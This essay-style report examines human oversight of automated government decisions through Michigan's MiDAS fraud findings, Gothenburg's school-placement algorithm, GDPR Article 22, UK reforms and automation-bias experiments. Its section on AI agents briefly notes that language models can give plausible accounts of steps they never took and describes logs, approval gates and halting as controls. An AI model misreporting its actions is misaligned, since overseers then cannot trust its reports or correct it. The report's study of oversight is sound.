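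Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, which LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* reproduces in English, sets the minimum conditions. Officials must review the cases that the system flags and comprehensively review a sufficient number of randomly selected ones. They must also be able to choose further cases themselves. The authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

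The random cases let the authority estimate how much the software misses. Cases that officials choose because they look odd may turn up more errors, but they don't represent the whole caseload, so the authority can't use them for the estimate.

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of one German state, explains how a comprehensive review of a tax return differs from the ordinary handling of a flagged one. The software attaches hints to a return, for example when a figure differs sharply from the previous year's, and staff are normally supposed to deal only with those hints. When a return is selected at random, they must also look beyond them. Otherwise they would check only what the software had already flagged, and the random check would reveal little about what it had missed.

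The Code doesn't specify how many cases are sufficient, and a small sample could easily miss a rare error. It also doesn't require officials to decide without seeing the system's result. The authorities must keep the details of the system secret if publishing them could jeopardise lawful taxation, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the checks are adequate. Section 88(5) is still a good model for other authorities because it requires officials to examine cases that the software did not flag.

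### Monitoring totals by group and over time

An analyst who monitors totals tracks grants, refusals, flags, average payments and successful appeals by group and month, and looks for unexplained differences, but doesn't decide any cases.

Suppose the office normally refuses 8% of claims from people with several employers, but refuses 14% in the month after a software update. If the group makes 1,000 claims a month, refusals have risen from 80 to 140, while chance alone rarely moves the number by more than about 17. The update probably changed something, and the analyst should find out what. If the group makes only 50 claims a month, refusals have risen from four to seven, and chance alone would produce seven or more in about one month in ten. An analyst who watches forty groups can also expect a couple of unusual figures a month even when nothing is wrong, and so should investigate a single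 unusual figure before drawing a conclusion from it.

Comparing figures over time reveals only changes, and Fault A has been present since the system launched, so it causes no jump in the figures. The average payment may also look right, because some claimants get too much and others too little. To find the fault, the analyst would have to suspect that irregular earnings matter, then compare payments to people with such earnings with what the statute entitles them to.

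Monitoring many decisions works better than reviewing single cases for detecting discrimination. In Sweden, the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet obtained data on thousands of applicants for benefits for parents of sick children whom a fraud-prediction algorithm had flagged. jmason.ie's *Here we go, with another predictive algorithm-driven bias machine* (2024) quotes their analysis, which found that the algorithm discriminated against women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a degree, a pattern nobody could have established from one applicant's file.

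The benefits office can approximate the error rates in Fault C in the same way. If fraud is rare in every group, nearly all claimants are honest, so the office can divide each group's false alarms by its total claims. It needs a random sample to confirm that fraud is that rare, and it needs to record claimants' country of birth, which some authorities avoid doing for privacy reasons.

### Michigan's fraud findings

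Michigan's unemployment agency carried out one of the larger output reviews on record, though only after its automated system had caused harm. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counted 53,633 cases the system flagged as fraud.

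The Associated Press (2017) reported in January 2017 that staff had since reviewed 22,427 cases, and that 93% of the findings made by computer alone were wrong. In another count, covering 40,195 computer-only cases, 85% were wrong. The agency then began re-examining about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had so far re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The Associated Press (2017) gave a figure of about 44% for the same batch.

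These figures are shares of accusations, not of all claims. Staff re-examined only the cases of people the agency had accused, so the figures don't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed.

Even with some staff involvement, almost half of the re-examined accusations lacked adequate support. The comparison doesn't establish that staff involvement halved the error rate, because cases weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and those that reached a member of staff may have differed from the start.

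The agency's reasons for the reversals help explain why. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's averaging. Staff who followed the agency's practice at the time had no reason to object to it, because the error was in the standard they were applying. Only about 13% of the re-examined cases were reversed for other reasons.

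A reversal also doesn't prove the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. In another 15% of reversals, staff reached the claimant and got information the agency hadn't had. A review of the existing files alone would have upheld at least some of those accusations.

The results didn't show everything that had gone wrong inside MiDAS. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

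### Gothenburg's school placements

In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg first used an algorithm to assign children to schools. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was among them, sued the city and describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*. Swedish law gave priority to parents' choices and, where distance counted, to the walking or cycling route. The software measured distance in a straight line. A wide river runs through Gothenburg, so children got places at schools that looked close but required a long journey by tram, bus and boat.

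Parents found this out by comparing their children's placements. The children in one class had been placed at eight different schools, and four who lived in the same block had been placed at four different ones. A single placement could look reasonable by itself, but it depended on all the others, because a child sent across the river took a place from someone who lived there.

The school authority could have made the same comparison before it published anything. All the placements came out together, so an official could have mapped them or counted the children placed more than eight kilometres away, which the city's rules forbade. According to Kronblad's account of the city auditors' report, the authority made only a few spot checks, partly because it feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual placements. It had also disregarded warnings from headteachers and the software's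 developers about straight-line distances. It later offered to correct the placements of 450 children beyond the eight-kilometre limit.

Kronblad asked the administrative court to rule on whether the code and the whole process were legal. She offered a list of actual placements and an analysis of how the algorithm must have worked to produce them. In a shorter account for FEPS (2025), she writes that she asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails and never got it. The city replied that the software had only supported human decisions, which mattered because municipalities could not yet lawfully automate such decisions. The court held that Kronblad had to prove otherwise and that her analysis was not enough. It never examined the algorithm, and the higher courts refused to hear an appeal.

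Meanwhile, the city's own officials conceded much of the problem. The head of the school administration apologised and promised rules that would follow the Education Act more clearly (Göteborgs Stad, *Skolval 2020*, 2020). The auditors found serious shortcomings and issued their most serious level of criticism (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). Kronblad says their report confirmed what she had inferred from the placements, but about 700 children still spent their entire lower secondary education at the wrong school.

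The outputs were enough to diagnose the fault but not to win the case. This was partly because a list of placements can't show whether an official considered each one, but mainly because the burden of proof fell on the claimant, who had no access to the system. Kronblad wants courts to shift the burden to the authority in such cases. That seems fair when a claimant presents a pattern as striking as Gothenburg's, since the authority can easily produce the rule it used.

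### Following an AI agent's actions

Reviewing outputs is more complicated when the system takes actions as well as giving answers. Rystrøm and colleagues treat AI agents separately because agents have different implications for public values such as accountability than other systems do.

Suppose the benefits office has an agent investigate flagged claims. It reads the form, searches the tax register, emails the employer to ask for payslips, updates the file, drafts a decision and releases or stops the payment. The final output may be a single line that clears the claim. A reviewer who reads only that line won't know if the agent emailed the wrong employer, or told the right one that the claimant was under investigation for fraud. She can lose her job because of that email even if the decision is correct.

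Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps for each claim and has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete only about 82% of claims without a mistake. Some mistakes will be harmless, and the agent may correct others itself, but a reviewer can't tell which without seeing the steps.

The reviewer therefore has to follow the process while it runs. The office can let the agent read files freely but require an official's approval before it emails anyone outside the office or stops a payment. Officials also need a way to halt the agent and a list of what it has already done, because halting it doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

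The office depends on logs to review everything the agent does without approval. A useful log records each instruction, each search and its result, each message sent, the time and the model version. The software that carries out the actions should write the log, not the agent, because language models can give plausible accounts of steps they never took. In Principle notes that the AI Act already requires organisations to keep the event logs of high-risk systems.

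Officials can apply the sampling method to these logs by reading complete runs chosen at random. They can also monitor totals, such as how many people's tax records the agent opens per claim. If that number rises from two to nine, someone should find out whose records the agent is reading. The logs of 5,000 investigations with 20 steps each contain 100,000 entries, so officials will probably need software to pick out suspicious ones. In Principle accepts such help as long as a person still understands what the system is doing. The software also brings back the selection problem, since officials who read only the entries it flags will never see what it misses.

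### Faults A to D in the outputs

The three methods have very different chances of finding the benefits office's four faults. The figures are based on the assumptions that Fault A changes the result of 2,000 claims a year and that the office re-decides 300 random claims.

| Fault | Check before the decision takes effect | Random sample, decided again | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: earnings rule misstates the statute | Only if the official recalculates from the statute | Over 99% chance of including an affected claim | Only if the analyst separates irregular earners |
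| B: another woman's earnings | Yes, if the official asks for payslips | 0.3% chance of including her claim | No |
| C: more false flags for people born abroad | No | Unlikely, with only about ten false alarms in the sample | Yes |
| D: harsh but lawful refusal | Yes, if the official may question the law's effect | Small chance of including her claim, and the officer may agree with the refusal | No |

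Reviewing outputs is a good way to find Fault A, provided the reviewers work from the statute. Several wrong results for people with irregular earnings would point to the income rule, and someone could then look for the mistake in the code.

Catching Fault B depends on whether an official looks at that particular claim. The fraud model didn't flag it, so at this office no official looks at it until the claimant complains.

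Whether reviewers find fault D depends on what the office asks them. A case officer asked only what the statute requires will refuse the woman with the dying brother, and the office will record that the officer and the software agree. If the office also asks on the review form whether the result seems unreasonable, the officer can say so. The office may still have no power to pay her, but the responsible manager can take the case to the people who can change the law.

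## What makes a case officer's review count as human involvement

Case officers at the benefits office read all 5,000 claims that the fraud model flags each year. Under European and British data protection law, their decisions still count as automated unless the officers' involvement is meaningful. A person's involvement is meaningful if they consider the case themselves before the decision takes effect and could, in practice as well as formally, reach a different result from the software's.

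That ability depends on the officer's competence, time, independent judgement, access to the facts of the case and authority to depart from the output. Neither the EU nor the UK legislation lists these elements, which come from regulators, a parliamentary committee and legal writers.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that refusing a social benefit is a legal effect. It traces the idea behind the right to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone.

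Article 22 of the GDPR describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, report that most legal writers and two Dutch courts agree. The difference matters because a claimant can't invoke the right if she doesn't know that software refused her claim.

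The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need the third. Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but only where the organisation relies on a contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR does not specify which ones would be suitable. A bank's customer therefore has a clearer right to a human reviewer under the GDPR than a benefit claimant does.

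The benefits office needs an authorising law for the 95,000 claims that no official sees. It doesn't need one for the flagged claims if the case officers' involvement is meaningful, so an authority without such a law has a strong incentive to put an official's name on every decision.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) summarises the regulators' guidelines as requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers several sources of information. If officials apply automated profiles to people but have no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The same standard applies whether the official acts before the decision or reviews it later at the person's request.

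### What an official needs in order to disagree

An official's authority is easy to judge at the extremes. For example, the Australian aged-care assessors who can't change their digital tool's result have none. It is harder to judge when officials may override the software but have to give reasons only when they do.

Suppose the benefits office's software starts to propose a refusal for every flagged claim. The case officer can accept the proposal with one click, but she must write half a page and get her supervisor's signature to reject it. She has the legal power to disagree, and the office has good reason to ask for an explanation, which may reveal a fault in the system. But an officer with a long queue will probably disagree less often than she should. The office could fix this by asking for a short reason for either decision, such as which documents she checked and what they showed.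 A one-sided rule gives a regulator good reason to look at how officers use their power, though it doesn't prove that the review is a token one.

One test of human involvement is whether reviewers depart from the proposed outcome often enough to prove that they really can, according to a consultancy's blog post, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). But to interpret the override rate, the office needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate, such as the one it gets from re-deciding a random sample. If 1% of a system's proposals are wrong, careful officers will override about 1% of them. But in the year when 4,400 of the 5,000 flagged claims were honest, officers who overrode only 1% of proposed refusals would have wrongly refused at least 4,350 people.

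A reviewer's competence could mean knowing benefits law or understanding the software. An experienced case officer may read a fraud score of 83 out of 100 as an 83% probability of fraud. But the score may only rank claims, and the average flagged claim had only a 12% chance of being fraudulent. A data scientist would be less likely to misread the score but might not know whether the statute counts a sick brother's pension. Explaining the score to the case officer is probably easier than teaching the data scientist benefits law.

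An organisation may also have to show that its reviewers are competent. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained those employees' qualifications and knowledge.

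It is hard to judge whether officials have adequate access to the facts when they use the UK Home Office's asylum tools. The Home Office has tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In its 2025 evaluation of a pilot, the tool saved officials about 23 minutes a case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of any adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or whether they discriminate.

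The summary doesn't recommend anything, and the official can open the transcript, but that access shouldn't count for much if officials rarely use it. If she reads the whole transcript every time, the tool saves her little time. If she checks only the passages the summary refers to, she may catch a misquotation, but she won't notice if the summary left out the applicant's account of being tortured. For a decision this serious, she needs to read the transcript before she refuses the application.

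How much time a case officer has for each claim depends partly on the system's settings. A full-time officer works about 1,670 hours a year, so if she handles all 5,000 flagged claims, she has 20 minutes for each. If the responsible manager lowers the threshold and the model flags 20,000 claims, she has five minutes. This change may make her review a token one, even though her powers and instructions are the same.

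A deadline can also leave a decision without human involvement. For example, an office might let the software's proposal take effect if no official acts within two days. If no official opens the file in that time, no one has been involved in the decision, even though an official could have stopped it.

Independence is the hardest element to test. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's result. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department and was writing in a personal capacity.

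Suppose a case officer sees a high fraud score, reads the whole file and agrees that the claim is fraudulent. She may have reached that view independently, or she may have looked for fraud because the score led her to expect it. Experiments on reviewers suggest that people often lean towards an answer they have already seen, and she may not know whether she did. Agreement with the software should not always be treated as token, since the software is sometimes right.

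The office can improve reviews by having officers record a provisional view before they see the software's proposal. This works less well for fraud flags, because an officer knows a claim has been flagged as soon as it reaches her desk. The office could mix randomly chosen unflagged claims into the same pile. Officers would then have to find out from the file whether anything was wrong, and the office would get some of the random checks it needs anyway.

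### When a score or an automatic block is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied the score while the bank made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have been left without protection, because these rules would have required an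 explanation of the score from the bank, which generally would not know how it was calculated, and not from SCHUFA, which did.

The judgment concerned a contract, but the reasoning also fits a public authority that acts on another body's score. Suppose the tax authority calculated the fraud scores and the benefits office refused 4,900 of the 5,000 claims above the threshold. The office would be drawing strongly on the score, and the tax authority could hardly say that it only provided information. If case officers instead refused only the 600 claims in which they found fraud, the score would look more like a reason to investigate. The court didn't set a percentage, so cases in between are uncertain.

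To find out whether a decision is automated, an authority therefore has to check how closely the results follow the score, not just who signed the decision.

According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the Dutch data protection authority decided on 17 August 2026 to fine Uber about €825 million. It was among the largest fines under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low.

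The regulator found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked on the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was significant because they couldn't take rides or earn money through Uber while it blocked their accounts. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed. According to Hennis, Uber considers the fine disproportionate and says people are involved in these decisions today.

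Because the regulator found no human intervention at all, its decision offers little guidance on how much would have been enough. Its treatment of temporary blocks could matter more to public authorities. At the benefits office, a high fraud score stops the payment before any case officer opens the file. By the regulator's reasoning, that stop could itself be an automated decision, even if a careful officer clears the claim three weeks later. Such stops would have affected 4,400 honest people in the year with that many false alarms.

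The comparison with Uber's drivers is inexact because they lost an income they already had, while a new claimant is waiting for a first payment. It is closer when the office suspends an existing allowance. Mir's view that selecting a claim for investigation is a lighter step than revoking a benefit is more convincing when payments continue during the investigation. The office could avoid the problem by continuing to pay until an officer has looked at the file, or by having an officer confirm each decision to stop payment before it takes effect.

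### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, for example to produce a fraud score. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets the government make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

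| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Prohibited, unless a contract, explicit consent or an authorising law allows it | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
| The same, using health or other sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest | Prohibited, with limited exceptions |
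| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and to contest the decision; where a law authorises the decision, that law sets them | Information about the decision, plus the same three rights |
| Significant decision with meaningful human involvement | Outside the article | Outside the safeguards |

The UK's reform weakens one incentive for token review, because a British office no longer needs an official's signature to make most automated decisions lawful. But the office can still avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by having an official sign. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, stresses that Article 22C doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. A claimant refused by software alone can therefore demand a human reviewer under data protection law, while one refused by an official who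 saw a fraud score has to rely on an ordinary appeal. This makes sense if the official really considered the case. If she didn't, the claimant has the right to a reviewer but may be unable to prove it.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in guidance on AI written under the old Article 22 that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. By that standard, a case officer who only checks that the score exceeds the threshold is not meaningfully involved, because the software has already made that comparison.

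The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the government to pass a dedicated AI Bill with a new regulator. It also thinks technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments, so the committee's standard for reviewers remains a recommendation.

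### How much of the system must a case officer understand?

English public law may require more of the signing official than data protection law does. Huq, writing in December 2026, bases his argument on *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords decision about grammar schools. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective schools but had little time to choose pupils for them, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's plan unreasonable and ordered it to carry out an earlier scheme to replace those schools.

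Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not informed himself well enough to give the order.

Huq argues that the same duty applies to an official who relies on AI. If the software materially influences a decision, a reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the official has to ask depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the output. A case officer who refuses a claim mainly because of its score is in much the same position as the minister if she hasn't found out how often the scores are wrong.

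The duty would be useful because it covers decisions that an official really did make, which Article 22C does not. The main difficulty is that courts enforce it lightly. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that what to investigate is primarily the authority's decision, and that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

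Huq's reading is plausible for an authority that never tested its system. It would help less against an authority that ran a mediocre test, because a court would probably accept that a reasonable person could have been satisfied with the test. In *Bridges*, the facial recognition case, the claimant could rely on a more specific duty in equality law to investigate whether the software discriminated.

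None of this requires a case officer to read code or model weights. She needs to know the things that would change how she reads a file:

- What the score predicts. The model learned from past investigations, so a high score means that a claim resembles those in which investigators found fraud.
- What the software didn't look at. If it never reads claimants' letters, an innocent explanation in a letter can't have lowered the score.
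- How often flags are wrong. An officer who knows that 88 of 100 flagged claims are honest will look for an ordinary explanation first.
- Why the software flagged this claim, if anyone can tell. "Two changes of address in a year" gives her something to check, while "83 out of 100" doesn't.

For the rule-based part of the system, she needs the statute and an account of which rule carries out which provision.

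Some facts are more useful to the responsible manager than to the case officer. If she learns that the model wrongly flags people born abroad five times as often as others (Fault C), she could give those claimants the benefit of the doubt. But she would then be applying a different standard of proof according to where someone was born, and her colleagues might not do the same. The manager can have the model changed for everyone. The authority as a whole therefore has to know considerably more about the system than any one case officer. Technical staff can find out most of it once for each version, and the manager can give officers a page or two on what affects their work.

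### Weak enforcement and the token signature

Critics often object that these rules have achieved very little. Lazcoz and de Hert call Article 22 an unenforceable "second-class right" and note that authorities rarely enforced its predecessor, Article 15 of a 1995 directive, which was easy to circumvent. A challenge to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, succeeded in 2020 without depending on Article 22. The court in The Hague judged the legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and gave no opinion on whether SyRI fell within the GDPR's definition.

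Enforcement has increased since then. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined Foodinho, a delivery platform, €2.6 million, partly because the company lacked the safeguards in Article 22(3). The Uber fine is more than 300 times as large. But both cases concerned companies and their workers, so they are weak evidence that regulators will pursue a ministry.

Token signatures are also hard to detect. Levitina explains that an organisation can add a nominal reviewer, conclude that its decisions are no longer solely automated, and then decide that it needn't tell people about the software. A claimant who sees only an official's name on the letter has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Claimants who do suspect it may face the same burden of proof that Charlotta Kronblad faced in Gothenburg.

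Lazcoz and de Hert reply that human involvement should be treated as a procedural duty of the organisation, not mainly as an individual's right. Article 5(2) of the GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with data protection principles, and they must assess the risks of automated decision-making in a data protection impact assessment. The authority would use that assessment to show how officials' involvement is meaningful, and would keep it up to date for as long as it uses the system. Levitina would add requirements for the reviewers' qualifications and checks on their performance. She would also have organisations tell people in every case about the software and how much of the decision a person made.

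At the benefits office, such a record could include how many claims each officer handles, how long they spend on each one, which documents they open, and how often they overrule the software compared with how often it is wrong. A regulator could ask for it without waiting for a complaint. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes a similar approach to hiring in Colorado, where the rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer saw it beforehand. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the reviewer's other sources, time and power to decide differently.

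The procedural duty addresses token signatures better than weak enforcement, because somebody still has to ask for the record and read it. Levitina herself warns of "compliance washing", and an impact assessment that merely states that trained staff review all cases would be as much a formality as the reviews it describes. Figures on how long reviews take and how often officers override the system are harder to misrepresent. The authority may also learn from them that its officers can't review cases properly at the current volume. It can then hire more officers or flag fewer claims. If it does neither, it should stop describing the decisions as human and give claimants the safeguards for automated decisions.

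## How well officials catch a system's errors

A case officer who has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the software still cannot help a claimant unless she notices that its output is wrong. Laws that require human oversight generally rest on the assumption that a trained official will notice such errors. Researchers have tested this assumption on civil servants, child-protection staff, radiologists, bankers and members of the public, with very mixed results.

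### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software's output, and ten of those concern risk-scoring tools in the United States. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

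Green first argues that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption behind these rules. For example, police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

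His second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that policymakers should improve or stop using a system they trust so little that they want officials to override it regularly. This is persuasive for a biased fraud model or a wrongly coded income rule, which the benefits office can correct for everyone. It is less persuasive when the system applies a correct rule to someone else's earnings. Better software would prevent some of these mix-ups, but an official with the claimant's payslips could catch the rest.

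He proposes a two-stage procedure for high-stakes systems. The agency first justifies in writing why the decision suits an algorithm at all, and provides evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. It would normally get that evidence from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system, and would keep monitoring those officials after launch. The public or an elected body then reviews this report and must approve it before the agency can use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

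It seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency, since it chose the system and controls the data. The experiments would be expensive for a small municipality, though several that buy the same product could share them. Green's criticism also covers only people who judge an output when the software produces it, not a lawyer who compares the code with the statute or officers who decide a random sample of claims again.

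The EDPS made a similar criticism in 2025, when it listed assumptions about oversight that it considers false. One is that software will refer unusual cases to a person. A welfare system should alert an official when a claimant's declared income conflicts with the records, but it will do so only if someone has built in that check. Another is that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. The EDPS warns that the combination can have a person's slowness and a machine's inflexibility.

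### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may act on wrong advice, for example by refusing an honest claimant because of a high fraud score, or they may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a system's errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

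Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to follow either one when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly. The researchers call this selective adherence.

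The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither pattern. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result is encouraging, but the experiment only compared responses to advice from an algorithm and from an expert, so officials may still trust both too much.

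*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

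One group chose without AI. A second got recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how the model had graded each characteristic, including gender.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women, while those using the discriminatory model favoured men. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A manager could mistake this much disagreement for independent judgment, even though the discriminatory model had changed which sex the staff favoured.

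These participants were not officials, and choosing between strangers who did arithmetic is very different from deciding a benefits claim. But their interviews suggest a problem that public authorities could share. Participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

More recent work helps explain why people leave errors uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An office adds the same kind of effort when it requires officials to write half a page of reasons every time they disagree with a system.

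Language models may make mistakes harder to notice because their fluent explanations make an answer more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. There is little evidence so far on how often serving officials catch such mistakes. The Home Office counted faulty AI summaries of asylum interviews, but that count doesn't show how many of the faults officials caught. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) finds that language models alone can't reproduce the discussion and repeated revision through which child welfare caseworkers reach decisions. This is a good reason to keep caseworkers in charge, but it doesn't show how many faulty summaries they would correct. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report a similar gap in hiring, where few studies compare the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by both together.

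### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, they have done so with a score of 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in view. The fault returned zeros for some facts about families, so some displayed scores were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

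Screeners were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real need and were not just being cautious.

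Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases with the label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they had noticed some of the mistakes. Some of the wrongly labelled families they investigated may have needed it for reasons that the score didn't cover. There was little sign that screeners noticed overestimates below the highest scores.

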